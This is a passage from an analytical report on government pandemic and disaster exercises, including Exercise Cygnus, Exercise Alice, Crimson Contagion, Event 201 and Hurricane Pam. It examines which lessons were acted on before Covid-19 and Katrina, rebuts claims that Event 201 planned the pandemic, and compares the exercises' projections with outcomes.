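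Work on social care guidance had stopped, and officials had no plans to produce any at that stage. In another document from the same month, reported by openDemocracy, a separate influenza board listed adult social care first among work "not prioritised for the next 6 months". Reed told the Inquiry that preparing the care sector for a pandemic was important but "was not a priority", because preparing it for a no-deal exit mattered more at the time.

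Members of the readiness board then agreed on a re-test, which most of the lessons had never had. They proposed a new pandemic exercise for March or April 2020, with about six local resilience forums taking part and a focus on local decisions and excess deaths. The Department for Work and Pensions representative recalled that three earlier exercises had moved the work forward, while a Ministry of Defence official thought an exercise was a costly way to add momentum. The board next met on 23 January 2020, eight days before the first confirmed UK cases.

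The table tracks five of the board's products. The bill, the deaths guidance and the social care plan were originally due in early 2018, and the board added the other two in its second year.

| Product | Deadline set in early 2018 | Deadline set in November 2018 | Position in November 2019 | Position in June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft pandemic bill | Summer 2018 | Mid-December 2018 for the UK government's clauses | Due 31 January 2020 | Used as the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020 |
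| Guidance on excess deaths | Summer 2018 | End of February 2019 | Due 31 March 2020 | Still in development |
| Guidance and plans for social and community care | Summer 2018 | End of March 2019, for community care only | Paused | Paused |
| Revised national pandemic strategy | February 2019 | End of March 2019, for a final draft | Paused | Waiting for the board's other work |
| Standard for local resilience forums | February 2019 | Under consultation, might be paused | Almost complete | Published |

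The last entry for the national strategy points to a weakness in the programme's design. Officials would not finish the strategy until every other strand was complete. The concept of operations, the subject of the first key learning outcome, and some of the public guidance had to wait for the strategy. One stalled strand, such as social care, could therefore delay documents that had little to do with it. In Wales, officials seem to have concluded that they should do nothing until the UK board had revised the strategy.

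### Fourteen of 22 incomplete

Officials reviewed each of the 22 lessons in an analysis that Hallett dates to June 2020 and that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later released. They considered eight lessons fully addressed, six partly addressed and eight still in progress, so 14 were incomplete. The Scottish Government assessed its own work separately and counted only eight of the 22 as incomplete when the pandemic struck, including expanding social care capacity and fitting protective masks to staff.

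The draft bill was the clearest success. It had a definite end product, and officials kept working on it through 2019, with a call to the devolved administrations the day before the November meeting. It covered matters such as closing schools and became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act. Officials also linked the Cygnus follow-up on social care to new powers that let councils streamline their procedures and prioritise people with the most pressing needs. These powers helped councils ration care but did not increase the supply. Hallett counted some of the work on excess deaths as complete, although the new guidance was unfinished.

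Other completed work was more modest. The Department of Health and Social Care set up a group to advise on moral and ethical questions, and used its advice on fair access to treatment during Covid-19. The transport department had a pandemic plan by June 2017. The prison service fully reviewed its preparedness, and officials said the review had helped in 2020.

Officials had less convincing grounds for marking some of the eight lessons "complete". They marked the lessons on population triage and hospital surge as complete on the basis of two unpublished internal briefing papers. NHS England was still developing the guidance for hospital staff, and intended to publish it only when a pandemic came. Hallett listed surge planning for health and social care among the work incomplete by January 2020. Officials also marked as complete the lesson on what the armed forces could offer. They had identified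 possible tasks for the military, but a 2018 military exercise in London had shown that available resources would not meet the potential demand. Current British guidance distinguishes between identifying a lesson and learning it, and by that standard these lessons had hardly been learned.

The count of 14 unfinished lessons has the opposite problem in places. One of them, on the use of antiviral drugs, could not have been completed before a pandemic because the final strategy would depend on the strain of influenza, so officials kept it under permanent review. But most of the 14 were tasks that officials could finish, such as a communications plan, guidance for care providers or a framework for managing deaths.

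### Did Yellowhammer help or hinder?

Katharine Hammond told the Inquiry that the programme was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived because officials had paused "elements" of it for Yellowhammer, The Independent reported. Ministers described Yellowhammer more favourably to the Inquiry. Oliver Dowden, who served in the Cabinet Office from 2018 to 2020, said it had made the UK "match fit" for the pandemic because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, and Michael Gove agreed. The Inquiry also heard that the government had come to understand essential supply chains better, built closer relations with industry and increased its stockpiles of critical medicines.

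The officials' 2020 analysis partly supports the ministers. During Yellowhammer, departments took part in two national exercises and gathered better data on social care. They also tried out new ways for local forums to report to Whitehall, some of which they used again during Covid-19.

Hallett acknowledged the benefits but answered that the whole preparedness system was under constant strain and relied on stopping work on one potential emergency to concentrate on another. She also concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. The dates support this conclusion, because before the board stopped meeting, the original deadline had passed and the bill and the deaths guidance were already behind their second.

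The two accounts are largely compatible. Yellowhammer gave the government more staff and better information, which are useful in almost any crisis, but it interrupted work specific to a pandemic. Extra officials in 2020 could not give care homes guidance that their colleagues had stopped writing in 2019. This interruption is a fair explanation for the lost year, but the delays of 2017 and early 2018 need another one.

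### Exercise Alice

In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, British health officials held Exercise Alice in London to rehearse a coronavirus outbreak. The disease was MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), which is highly deadly and had caused a serious outbreak in South Korea the year before. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Officials regarded this as a large outbreak, but it was tiny compared with the pandemic in Cygnus.

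Participants from the Department of Health, NHS England and Public Health England agreed that they would need trained staff, protective equipment and enough beds from the start. They discussed how South Korea had managed, including its quarantine of about 17,000 people and its temperature screening at the border. They debated whether isolation should be voluntary or enforced, whether people could isolate in hotels and what legal right the authorities had to restrict people's movement. One suggestion was to ask contacts to stay at home and have health specialists get in touch with them every day.

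The exercise ended with 12 actions for officials, including developing a diagnostic test for MERS with a plan for increasing capacity, writing a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation for different kinds of contact. The Department of Health was responsible for giving each action an owner, but Hallett found that it never did.

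Sir Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior official from May 2016, told the Inquiry that some of the actions were "partially" pursued. Nobody completed the South Korean briefing paper or the planning for quarantine. The department had also begun to study quarantine in East Asia, but paused the work in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise", apparently before Cygnus took place. The study was still on hold in 2020.

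Completing all 12 actions would not have given the UK mass testing, because Exercise Alice involved dozens of cases and the test was for a different virus. But a briefing paper takes little work, and it would have described how South Korea responded to MERS by building a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. South Korea used that network to find and isolate Covid-19 cases from January 2020. In a review that September, the Department of Health and Social Care accepted that a fuller understanding of how Asian countries had responded "might have enabled us to start to build testing systems earlier".

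## What did Crimson Contagion and Event 201 find in 2019, and was there time to act?

Crimson Contagion found that the US department in charge of a pandemic could neither direct nor pay the rest of the government, and that the country could not make enough of the supplies it would need. American officials had only five months between the exercise and their first confirmed Covid-19 case, on 21 January 2020, and they spent nearly four of them writing the exercise up. British officials had more than three years between Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19. Event 201 was a much smaller exercise in October 2019, and its organisers published their recommendations four days before the first US case.

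### Four days in August

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion functional exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019. It had prepared with a tabletop exercise for its own staff in January, another for Chicago and Illinois in April and a seminar in May. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 15 Native American nations and pueblos, 74 local health departments or regional coalitions, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations. Staff worked from over 35 real operations centres, and role-players stood in for the states and agencies that did not take part.

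In the Crimson Contagion scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9, a bird flu, and carry it around the world when they fly home from Lhasa. Doctors find the first American case in Chicago. The H7N9 vaccine in the national stockpile does not match the new strain, though it can serve as a first, "priming" dose. The players joined 47 days after the first American case, when HHS had declared a public health emergency and the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared a pandemic. Forecasts in the scenario gave 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

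Like Cygnus, the exercise therefore skipped the early weeks. The 47th day of Covid-19 in the United States was 8 March 2020. By then the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, had lost at least three weeks to a faulty test kit, according to *Historically Unprepared* (2022). Democratic staff of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (HSGAC), which had also investigated Katrina, wrote that report. They had a political interest in blaming the Trump administration, but their dates and quantities are easy to check.

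Some of the exercise went well. On the third day the White House National Security Council called a "snap" online meeting, and 24 of the 29 departments and agencies invited joined without serious technical trouble. Leaders from HHS and FEMA met every day. Existing plans did not explain how the two would work together in a disaster that FEMA was not leading, so the leaders sketched this out on the first day.

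### A lead department that could not give orders

In a hurricane, the president declares an emergency or a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main American disaster law. The declaration opens the Disaster Relief Fund, and FEMA can then use "mission assignments" to order other departments to do particular jobs and pay them for the work. FEMA's authority over the response depends heavily on being able to do both.

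For an influenza pandemic, federal plans from 2017 and 2018 named the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as the lead agency, rather than FEMA. A 2016 presidential directive allowed a department other than FEMA to lead the response to an unusual threat, but it gave that department no way to assign work to other departments or pay for it. HHS could buy help from them under the Economy Act of 1932, if it had the money. The Public Health Service Act put the health secretary in charge of medical and public health teams, but a severe pandemic would also cause problems outside medicine. A 2003 directive, still in force, gave the lead in domestic emergencies to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes FEMA.

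Officials began Crimson Contagion with two ideas of what "lead agency" meant. Some thought HHS ran the whole response, while others thought it ran the medical side and FEMA dealt with the wider consequences. They ended up practising the second arrangement. HHS and FEMA each sent the White House a briefing for senior leaders, who could not tell which was official. FEMA asked HHS what support to request from other departments, but often got no answer before the exercise ended.

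The states had similar difficulties. They did not know whether to send supply requests to the CDC or to HHS's preparedness office. There was no standard form, so they wrote their requests as essays. When nobody acknowledged the requests, the states sent them again, which added to the backlog.

Much of this confusion returned in 2020. HHS was formally the lead agency from January, working through a White House task force. On 26 February Vice President Mike Pence took over the task force, and the health secretary learned of it only shortly before the public announcement. On 2 March the secretary assigned the department's response to Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary who had directed Crimson Contagion. HSGAC found that Kadlec learned of this from a news report. The task force later dropped him from its meetings.

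A federal response plan issued in mid-March again confirmed that HHS was in charge. On 18 March President Trump ordered FEMA's administrator to take over the next day. FEMA had never led the response to an infectious disease, and no pandemic plan had provided for it to do so. The head of its national coordination centre recalled the "surreal experience" of reorganising the government in two hours. Officials told the Senate staff that the change caused confusion at first but improvements later. The improvements fit the findings of Crimson Contagion, because FEMA had a system for assigning tasks to other departments and HHS did not.

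### Ten billion dollars at once

Officials at the snap meeting estimated that manufacturing vaccines alone would cost $6.2 billion. Antiviral drugs, protective equipment and syringes would cost several billion more, and HHS concluded that it would need over $10 billion as soon as scientists identified the new strain. It would need the money that early because manufacturers would not start on a vaccine until they were paid, and other countries would buy up the masks while the US government looked for the money.

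HHS had a Public Health Emergency Fund, but Congress had put no new money into it since 1999. The Disaster Relief Fund was a doubtful alternative. The Stafford Act's definition of a "major disaster" does not mention pandemics. Its definition of an "emergency" is broader, but an emergency had been declared for a disease only twice, both times in 2000, for West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey. Even with a declaration, HHS thought the fund probably could not buy vaccines. The remaining option was a special appropriation from Congress, but it could take two months or more after the request before HHS could spend the money.

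The lack of money also affected what the states were willing to do. During the exercise, the CDC advised them to delay opening schools by six weeks. Chicago's health department roughly estimated that closures would cost the city $40 million a week, and states became reluctant to follow the advice until they knew that emergency funds were coming. Illinois and Chicago asked to spend existing federal grants on the response. HHS and the CDC agreed verbally, for 30 days, but never sent the written approval that the city and state needed to use the money.

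In early February 2020 the health secretary, Alex Azar, told the White House budget office that the government would need a large appropriation. The White House sent Congress a request on 24 February, 34 days after the first confirmed US case. The budget office wrote at the time that no agency had been "inhibited in response efforts due to resources or authorities". Numerous federal officials told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (HSGAC) that agencies had been inhibited in this way.

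Congress then moved much faster than the planners had assumed, and Trump signed an $8.3 billion package on 6 March. Of the 45 days between the first case and the signature, 34 passed before the White House requested the money. The exercise's participants had correctly identified a dangerous delay, but they expected Congress to cause it, and most of it came from the administration.

The legal obstacle to using the Disaster Relief Fund, which had puzzled officials in August, proved easier to overcome than HHS had feared. On 13 March, more than seven weeks after the first case, Trump released the money by declaring a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act. A week later he began approving major disaster declarations, starting with New York, and by 11 April all fifty states had one.

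### Masks, syringes and drugs

The largest gap was in manufacturing. HHS concluded that the United States lacked the factories or raw materials for almost everything it would need in an influenza pandemic, including vaccines, drugs, needles, syringes and N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect hospital staff. It could not count on imports either, because world production would also fall short and HHS expected other governments to keep supplies for their own citizens. Kadlec (2019) recalled in *Flu Season*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, that countries with vaccine factories had restricted exports during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

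The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government powers over private industry, including control over how scarce goods are distributed. When the exercise ended, the officials at the snap meeting were still unable to work out whether, or how, they could use the Act to make companies produce medical supplies in a pandemic.

When Covid-19 arrived, the national stockpile held 12.5 million N95 respirators, many past their expiry date. The CDC had estimated some years earlier that health workers would need at least 1.7 to 3.5 billion in a pandemic. By early February 2020, China had nationalised its production of medical supplies and several other countries had restricted exports. American officials were slow to respond. That month the State Department let flights bringing Americans home carry 17.8 tons of donated protective equipment to China. In mid-February HHS said there were "no known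 immediate problems" with medical supplies.

The government signed its first large contracts for protective equipment on 21 March. They included 598 million N95 respirators from five manufacturers, but deliveries began only in May, and less than 2 per cent of the order arrived that month. In January, February and March, one American manufacturer had offered to increase production, but officials had declined to pursue the offers. When they offered the company a one-year contract in May, it refused because one year was too short.

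The exercise had also foreshadowed arguments over who should get the available supplies. One state asked for its full allocation of ventilators and vaccine from federal stocks, believing they were already set aside for it. HHS refused, based on its own assessment of conditions there. Afterwards, HHS recommended that its preparedness office consider publishing a strategy for deciding such requests.

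In March 2020 officials divided the stockpile's protective equipment by state population. New Jersey, in the middle of a surge, received less than 5 per cent of the N95 respirators it had requested. North Dakota had requested none and received more than 73,000. Officials did not decide to allocate by need until 19 April, the day they sent out the last of the equipment held for the states.

### What five months allowed

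By October 2019, HHS had a draft of its findings, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, marked "Do not distribute". The draft already included the unclear authority, the lack of funding and the inadequate supply chain. On 4 December, Kadlec told the House subcommittee about the funding and manufacturing problems, but his written testimony did not mention that HHS lacked the power to direct other departments. He signed the report's cover letter on 9 December, 43 days before the first confirmed US case. The final version is dated January 2020, and its handling instructions restricted it to people with a need to know. HHS released it in September 2020, after a freedom-of-information request.

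Many of the officials who would have to fix the problems had seen them firsthand in the exercise, so they did not need to wait for the final report. The main gaps were also known before the exercise. The 2009 pandemic, Ebola and Zika had shown a weakness in handling disasters that FEMA does not lead, which is why HHS designed the whole 2019 series around such disasters. The Government Accountability Office had asked for more than a decade for a clear division of leadership between HHS and Homeland Security. Kadlec pointed out that Congress had repeatedly funded outbreak responses after the outbreaks began. The protective equipment sent out from the stockpile in 2009 had never been replaced, and a 2017 memorandum to a White House budget official had warned of likely shortages of protective equipment, vaccines and syringes.

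HHS set no deadlines for its recommendations on authority, money and supplies, but we can roughly estimate how long each would have taken from the kind of action it required.

| Gap | What closing it required | Possible in five months? | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody was sure what "lead agency" meant | A White House decision and a written arrangement between HHS and FEMA | Yes | Auditors' recommendations, over a decade old |
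| Officials did not know whether the Stafford Act and the Defense Production Act applied | Opinions from government lawyers | Yes | Confusion over the Stafford Act at earlier events in the series |
| States had no standard way to request supplies, and no agreed rule for sharing them | A form, a tracking system and a published rule | Mostly | Auditors' calls for better coordination with states |
| HHS could not task or pay other departments | An executive order or new law, and money | In part, through an interim agreement with FEMA | Experience of 2009, Ebola and Zika |
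| No $10 billion for immediate use | An appropriation by Congress | Unlikely, though staff could have drafted the request | Late funding in earlier outbreaks |
| Too few respirators in the stockpile | Money, orders and months of production | Only a small part | Stocks not replaced after 2009 |
| Too little manufacturing in the United States | Years of investment | No | Export restrictions in 2009 and the 2017 memorandum |

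The first three repairs would have taken little work. FEMA already had a standard form for requesting resources, and HHS suggested that the stockpile's managers adopt it. Lawyers could have answered the question about the Stafford Act in the autumn. HHS had listed what a request to Congress should contain, so its budget staff could have written most of one before anyone had heard of the new virus, leaving blanks for the name of the disease and the amount.

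These repairs might not have changed much. Drafting the request in advance would have saved days, but in February 2020 the administration spent weeks deciding whether to make one. The president could have overridden an agreement on who was in charge, just as he replaced HHS within days of the mid-March plan that named it the lead. A plan for FEMA to take over if HHS could not cope would have held up better, because officials could have used it whenever the order came. HHS came close to suggesting this when it recommended revisiting the structures FEMA had first proposed for these plans.

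The manufacturing gap could not have been closed in the time available. On 19 September 2019, five weeks after the exercise, Trump signed an executive order that told HHS to estimate the cost of expanding domestic vaccine production, among other steps towards better influenza vaccines. HHS included this work in its recommendations. The estimate was a sensible first step, but many more were needed to produce a working factory, and the order did not cover masks. Purchase orders for respirators would have been more likely to be filled in September than the following March, when the whole world was competing for them, but the stockpile did not have the money to place them.

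The recommendations also had weaknesses that HSEEP is meant to prevent. Many asked an organisation only to "consider" something. Others, including the advice to develop a national strategy for distributing scarce supplies, had no owner. HHS addressed its recommendation for a $10 billion fund to Congress and the White House budget office, but it had no authority over either.

### Event 201

On 18 October 2019, two months after Crimson Contagion, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Event 201 in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Fifteen participants managed a different fictional pandemic. The Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, funded the exercise. The name comes from the organisers' estimate that the world has about 200 epidemics a year, one of which would eventually become a severe pandemic.

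The players in Event 201 came from business, government and public health. They included a deputy director of the CDC, the head of China's equivalent agency, a former deputy director of the CIA and executives from an airline, a parcel company and a medical supplier. For three and a half hours they watched recorded news broadcasts, heard briefings and discussed medical supplies, trade and travel, finance and communications. Nearly 130 people attended as an audience, and the event was livestreamed. No operations centre took part. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201*, the aim was to educate senior leaders rather than to test a particular organisation's procedures.

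In the scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs and then to people, starting on pig farms in Brazil. The organisers modelled it largely on SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, but made it easier to catch from people with mild symptoms. The virus spreads through crowded districts of South American cities and reaches Portugal, the United States and China through air travel. Cases double every week at first. Some countries contain the disease for a while, but travellers keep bringing it back, and there is no vaccine in the first year. The scenario ends after 18 months, with 65 million people dead.

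The three organisers then agreed on seven recommendations.

| Recommendation | Addressed to |
|---|---|
| Plan now for how companies' logistics, communications and distribution will help in a pandemic | Governments, international organisations and businesses |
| Enlarge international stockpiles of vaccines and drugs | Industry, national governments and international organisations |
| Keep travel and trade going during a severe pandemic | Countries, international organisations and transport companies |
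| Spend more on developing vaccines, treatments and tests and on manufacturing them quickly | Governments |
| Recognise the economic burden of pandemics and press for better preparation | Global business |
| Give priority to reducing the economic damage | International organisations |
| Develop ways to counter false information | Governments and the private sector |

### Can advice to everybody be ignored?

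Event 201's organisers released its seven recommendations on 17 January 2020 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2020), when officials in Wuhan were already dealing with the real outbreak. The dates alone make it hard to argue that governments ignored the recommendations, which would mean that they received them, could have acted on them and chose not to. Event 201 is nevertheless often cited alongside Crimson Contagion as a warning that governments ignored.

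Even with an earlier release, it would have been unclear who was supposed to respond. No government had commissioned the exercise or promised to respond to it, and the call for "governments" to spend more on vaccines did not give any particular minister a task or a deadline. The text under the headings is a little more specific. It proposes expanding an arrangement under which drug companies have agreed to supply influenza vaccine if the WHO asks for it, and it suggests that the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international panel, could help monitor progress. But the board could only have monitored the work, and the organisers did not name anyone to do it.

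It is reasonable to say that governments ignored the general message, which the same centre had been trying to get across through exercises since 2001. Governments routinely receive public advice from experts and are answerable for what they do with it, and two senior public health officials, one American and one Chinese, heard the discussion in October. "Ignored" is harder to justify for the individual recommendations. Two weeks after the organisers urged countries to maintain travel, the United States restricted travel from China. American officials may have considered the advice and rejected it, or they may never have read it. They were not obliged to reply, so there is no record of which happened.

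It is therefore fairer to call Event 201's warnings "unheeded" than "ignored". The harsher word, "ignored", fits at least some of Crimson Contagion's findings, because HHS ran the exercise, wrote the recommendations and could have carried out several of them itself.

### The claim that Event 201 planned the pandemic

As news of the outbreak spread, people asked the organisers of Event 201 whether they had predicted it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied on 24 January 2020 in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise*. It said that the scenario was fictional, that the organisers had explicitly said it was not a prediction, and that they did not now expect the new virus to kill 65 million people. It added that the figures used to model the fictional virus were not similar to those of the real one.

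Even after the reply, some people made much stronger claims. The rapper Pitbull suggested in 2020 that the pandemic was planned and that Event 201 had been a rehearsal for it, a claim the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated false. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in 2025, told the comedian Theo Von that the exercise showed officials already knew about Covid-19. Science Feedback's *Event 201 isn’t evidence that authorities knew or planned the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) found that he had no evidence connecting the exercise to the real virus. PolitiFact noted that similar claims about other exercises have kept returning since March 2020, including one that a simulation held in October 2022 was preparation for a planned pandemic in 2025.

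These claims depend on the choice of virus and the timing. The organisers did not need secret knowledge to choose a coronavirus, since SARS had killed 774 people, MERS had followed, and scientists knew that bats carried many more coronaviruses. British officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice more than three years earlier for much the same reasons. Institutions also hold pandemic exercises often enough that one was likely to fall shortly before a real pandemic. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) pointed out that earlier exercises had not been followed by similar outbreaks. In 2018 the same centre had run one called Clade X, about an invented virus with flu-like symptoms.

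## How accurate were the warnings?

The exercises' findings about missing buses, hospital capacity, money and authority were mostly right, but their forecasts of the disasters themselves were often poor, in one case wrong by a factor of more than forty. The organisers of Event 201 denied having predicted Covid-19. Others have claimed that other exercises did predict disasters, and the Senate committee's chapter *Hurricane Pam* concluded that Katrina "in fact was predicted", but these claims are only partly right.

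### Projections and outcomes

The table compares the main projections and findings with what happened. Katrina's death toll comes from the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina*, by Knabb, Rhome and Brown. The report's 2023 revision lowered an earlier count of more than 1,800. The British figure, from The Week's *The countries best and worst prepared for another pandemic*, covers only deaths within 28 days of a positive test and stops in late 2021. Hallett gives the worldwide figure for March 2024 and adds that the true number is probably far higher.

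| Exercise | Subject | Projection or finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | Deaths | 61,290 | 1,392 in all affected states |
| Hurricane Pam | Evacuation before landfall | 36 per cent | 80 to 90 per cent, by the contractor's estimate |
| Hurricane Pam | Flooding | 10 to 20 feet in New Orleans, from water flowing over the levees | About 80 per cent of the city under water, up to about 20 feet deep, after levees and floodwalls broke |
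| Hurricane Pam | Draining the city | More than 30 days | 43 days |
| Hurricane Pam | Shortages | Too few buses and drivers; no plan for hospitals surrounded by water | Both gaps still open |
| Hurricane Pam | Who was in charge | Planners never reached the subject | Governments disagreed over who should supply buses and relief |
| Exercise Cygnus | Deaths | 200,000 to 400,000 | 145,987 by late 2021 |
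| Exercise Cygnus | Shortages | Hospitals and social care could not expand enough | Millions of patients went without NHS treatment; social care plans still on hold |
| Exercise Cygnus | Who was in charge | No single document explained who did what | The Inquiry found blurred responsibilities |
| Crimson Contagion | Deaths | 586,000 in the US | More than 1 million |
| Crimson Contagion | Shortages | Masks, drugs, syringes and vaccines | Severe shortage of masks |
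| Crimson Contagion | Who was in charge | Officials disagreed about what "lead agency" meant | FEMA replaced HHS after two months |
| Event 201 | Deaths | 65 million worldwide in 18 months | Over 7 million reported in four years |
| Event 201 | Shortages | Stockpiles too small | Countries restricted exports of medical supplies |

The death tolls for Cygnus and Covid-19 are hard to compare, because the British government locked the country down in 2020 and the players in Cygnus never tried to stop their virus. It is better to compare Cygnus with what experts expected Covid-19 to do if it spread freely, and by that standard the scale of the exercise was reasonable. According to *Imagining pandemics now, and then*, a historical article from 2021, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson calculated in March 2020 that Covid-19 could kill 550,000 people in the UK, or 250,000 at best under the milder measures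 then being considered.

### Where Pam's forecast went wrong

Pam's worst error was its estimate of deaths. In *Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina*, a talk to emergency managers a few months after Katrina, Beriwal (2005) said that fewer people died than predicted largely because the evacuation was far more complete than her firm had assumed.

Her own figures suggest that the larger evacuation explains only part of the gap. Pam's projection was based on 64 per cent of people staying. If 10 to 20 per cent stayed for Katrina, three to six times fewer people were in danger than projected, but 44 times fewer died. Katrina also moved faster than the imaginary storm, and Knabb and colleagues think that most of New Orleans had winds of only Category 1 or 2. Rescue crews saved many people, and the firm may have assumed too high a death rate. An earlier FEMA work plan for the same project included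 a scenario with 5,000 deaths in the city, which was much closer.

Pam's planners were also wrong about how the water would get in. They assumed it would flow over the levees, which stops once the surge drops below the top. When a levee breaks, however, water keeps coming in until the levels on both sides are equal. Knabb and colleagues found that most of the breaks in Katrina happened after water pouring over the top had eroded the back of the levee or wall. A few walls failed before the water reached the top.

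Whether the levees overflowed or failed made little difference to the people planning rescues and shelters, because the projected depth was about right. It would have mattered to engineers, who would need to know whether to raise the walls or strengthen them. Pam's participants took the flood as given, so they had no reason to ask about the walls' height or strength. But Eric Tolbert, FEMA's former head of response, told Senate investigators that emergency managers had feared for years that the levees would either overflow or fail.

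Some of Pam's projections look more accurate than they were. In a comparison for the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Beriwal listed 20 inches of rain for Pam and 18 for Katrina, but the highest Louisiana total that Knabb and colleagues report is under 12. In the same comparison, she was open about other errors. Her firm had expected damage to 15 per cent of hospitals across 13 parishes, but two weeks after Katrina only three of the 29 medical facilities in New Orleans and neighbouring Jefferson Parish were fully working. The firm's projection of 786,359 people without electricity was close to the actual 881,400.

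### Why the findings about capacity held up better

Nobody can check a forecast about a storm or virus until the storm or virus arrives, but a finding about an organisation's current capacity can be checked immediately. The river town's generator had the wrong plug regardless of how deep the next flood would be. Similarly, New Orleans lacked bus drivers in July 2005, and HHS could not pay other departments in August 2019. Both facts could be checked at the time, and both would have caused trouble in a wide range of emergencies.

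Findings that depend on a quantity are less reliable, because the quantity comes from the scenario. British officials estimated that England would need nearly 65,000 critical care beds, assuming that nobody had tried to flatten the peak. The Pam workshop's figure of 600 buses and the FEMA supervisor's figure of 5,000 a day depended on guesses about how many people would be stranded. It was safe to conclude that there were too few buses, but not to say how large the shortage was.

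There is some wider evidence that exercises find real gaps. A 2023 review, *Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union*, compared ten lessons that the European Commission drew from Covid-19 with the recommendations of earlier European exercises and reviews. Eight of the ten matched an earlier recommendation, the oldest from 2005. But some of the lessons are so general that a match means little, such as that preparedness needs "constant investment, scrutiny and review", which an evaluator could write after almost any exercise. Some of the matches also came from rehearsals of chemical accidents.

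A list of gaps can be accurate but incomplete. The Pam workshops never got to reuniting families or keeping local government running, so the drafts contained no warnings about either.

### Did the UK prepare for the wrong pandemic?

Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Before Covid-19, the government's risk assessments contained just two scenarios for human infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, these were an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people and an outbreak of a new disease, modelled on SARS, that would kill 200. Neither scenario covered a new disease other than influenza that spread to millions, as Covid-19 did.

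Hallett accepted that influenza was the greatest pandemic risk and still is. Because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do, she rejected the argument of several witnesses and departments that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Katharine Hammond answered that her secretariat did not have the staff to plan for several kinds of pandemic.

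The choice of virus may have mattered less than the belief that nobody could stop it. The national strategy of 2011 stated that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, and aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Matt Hancock told the Inquiry that this doctrine was a bigger mistake than planning for influenza. He had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before Covid-19, so he had a reason to blame it, but the design of Cygnus supports his view. The exercise began in week seven, so the players would have practised only coping even if the virus had been a coronavirus. Hallett found that no exercise in the four nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown.

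Was that belief reasonable in 2016? Ferguson later said that he had not thought suppressing a respiratory disease was "really an option in the modern world" until China did it. But British officials had rehearsed a SARS outbreak in Exercise Shipshape in June 2003, which produced observations on contact tracing, quarantine and border checks. A similar exercise in Northern Ireland that December led to a call for more discussion of how to prevent the initial spread. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that tracing and isolation had controlled SARS abroad without a vaccine, an effective treatment or a rapid test. SARS was easier to contain than Covid-19, so this evidence did not prove that containment would work in a pandemic, but it was enough to justify rehearsing containment.

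Other countries also concentrated on influenza. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a 2024 research agenda on global catastrophic risks, suggests that such exercises may have shaped what officials expected and left them unready for a different virus, though this is still a hypothesis.

### If officials had completed every Cygnus lesson

Hallett wrote that the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had implemented the lessons of past exercises. She was referring to all the exercises, not only Cygnus, and to a reformed system for running them. Elsewhere she lists what the exercises and other evidence had shown the country to need:

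- testing and contact tracing that could expand quickly
- a workable system of isolation
- border controls
- spare capacity in health and social care
- stocks of protective equipment and a way to distribute them
- protection for vulnerable people

Spare capacity was the only subject the 22 Cygnus lessons covered thoroughly. Carrying out the lessons would probably have helped care homes most, because the homes would have had guidance and officials would have known how many places were available. Councils would also have had finished guidance on managing deaths. But it would not have helped anyone find infected people in February 2020, because the scenario gave the evaluators no reason to recommend mass testing.

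Officials might even have done harm if they had acted only on the lesson about social care capacity. More places in social care would have let hospitals discharge patients faster under the NHS's plan for reverse triage. Without testing, some of those patients could have carried the virus into care homes.

Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had looked at Cygnus and the much smaller Exercise Alice together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Officials could have completed every action from both exercises without asking that question.

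### The Global Health Security Index

On 24 October 2019, six days after Event 201, one of the exercise's organisers, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published a much more favourable assessment of American and British preparedness. Its Global Health Security Index, produced with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Yamey and Wenham (2020) noted in *Time* that the United States came first and the UK second. Axios' *The U.K. was the most-prepared country for a pandemic* (2020) added that the UK ranked first for rapid response and for limiting the spread of an epidemic.

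Two months earlier, Crimson Contagion had found that the American lead department could not direct or pay the others. The two results are compatible. *The U.S. and COVID-19* (2020), the GHS Index's reply to critics, says that the American score of 83.5 out of 100 was only the best of a weak field, and that the index's main finding was that no country was fully prepared. The average score was slightly over 40, according to NACCHO, the association of American local health departments. A country can have better laboratories than any other and still have officials who don't know which of them is in charge. An exercise is much more likely than a scorecard to reveal this.

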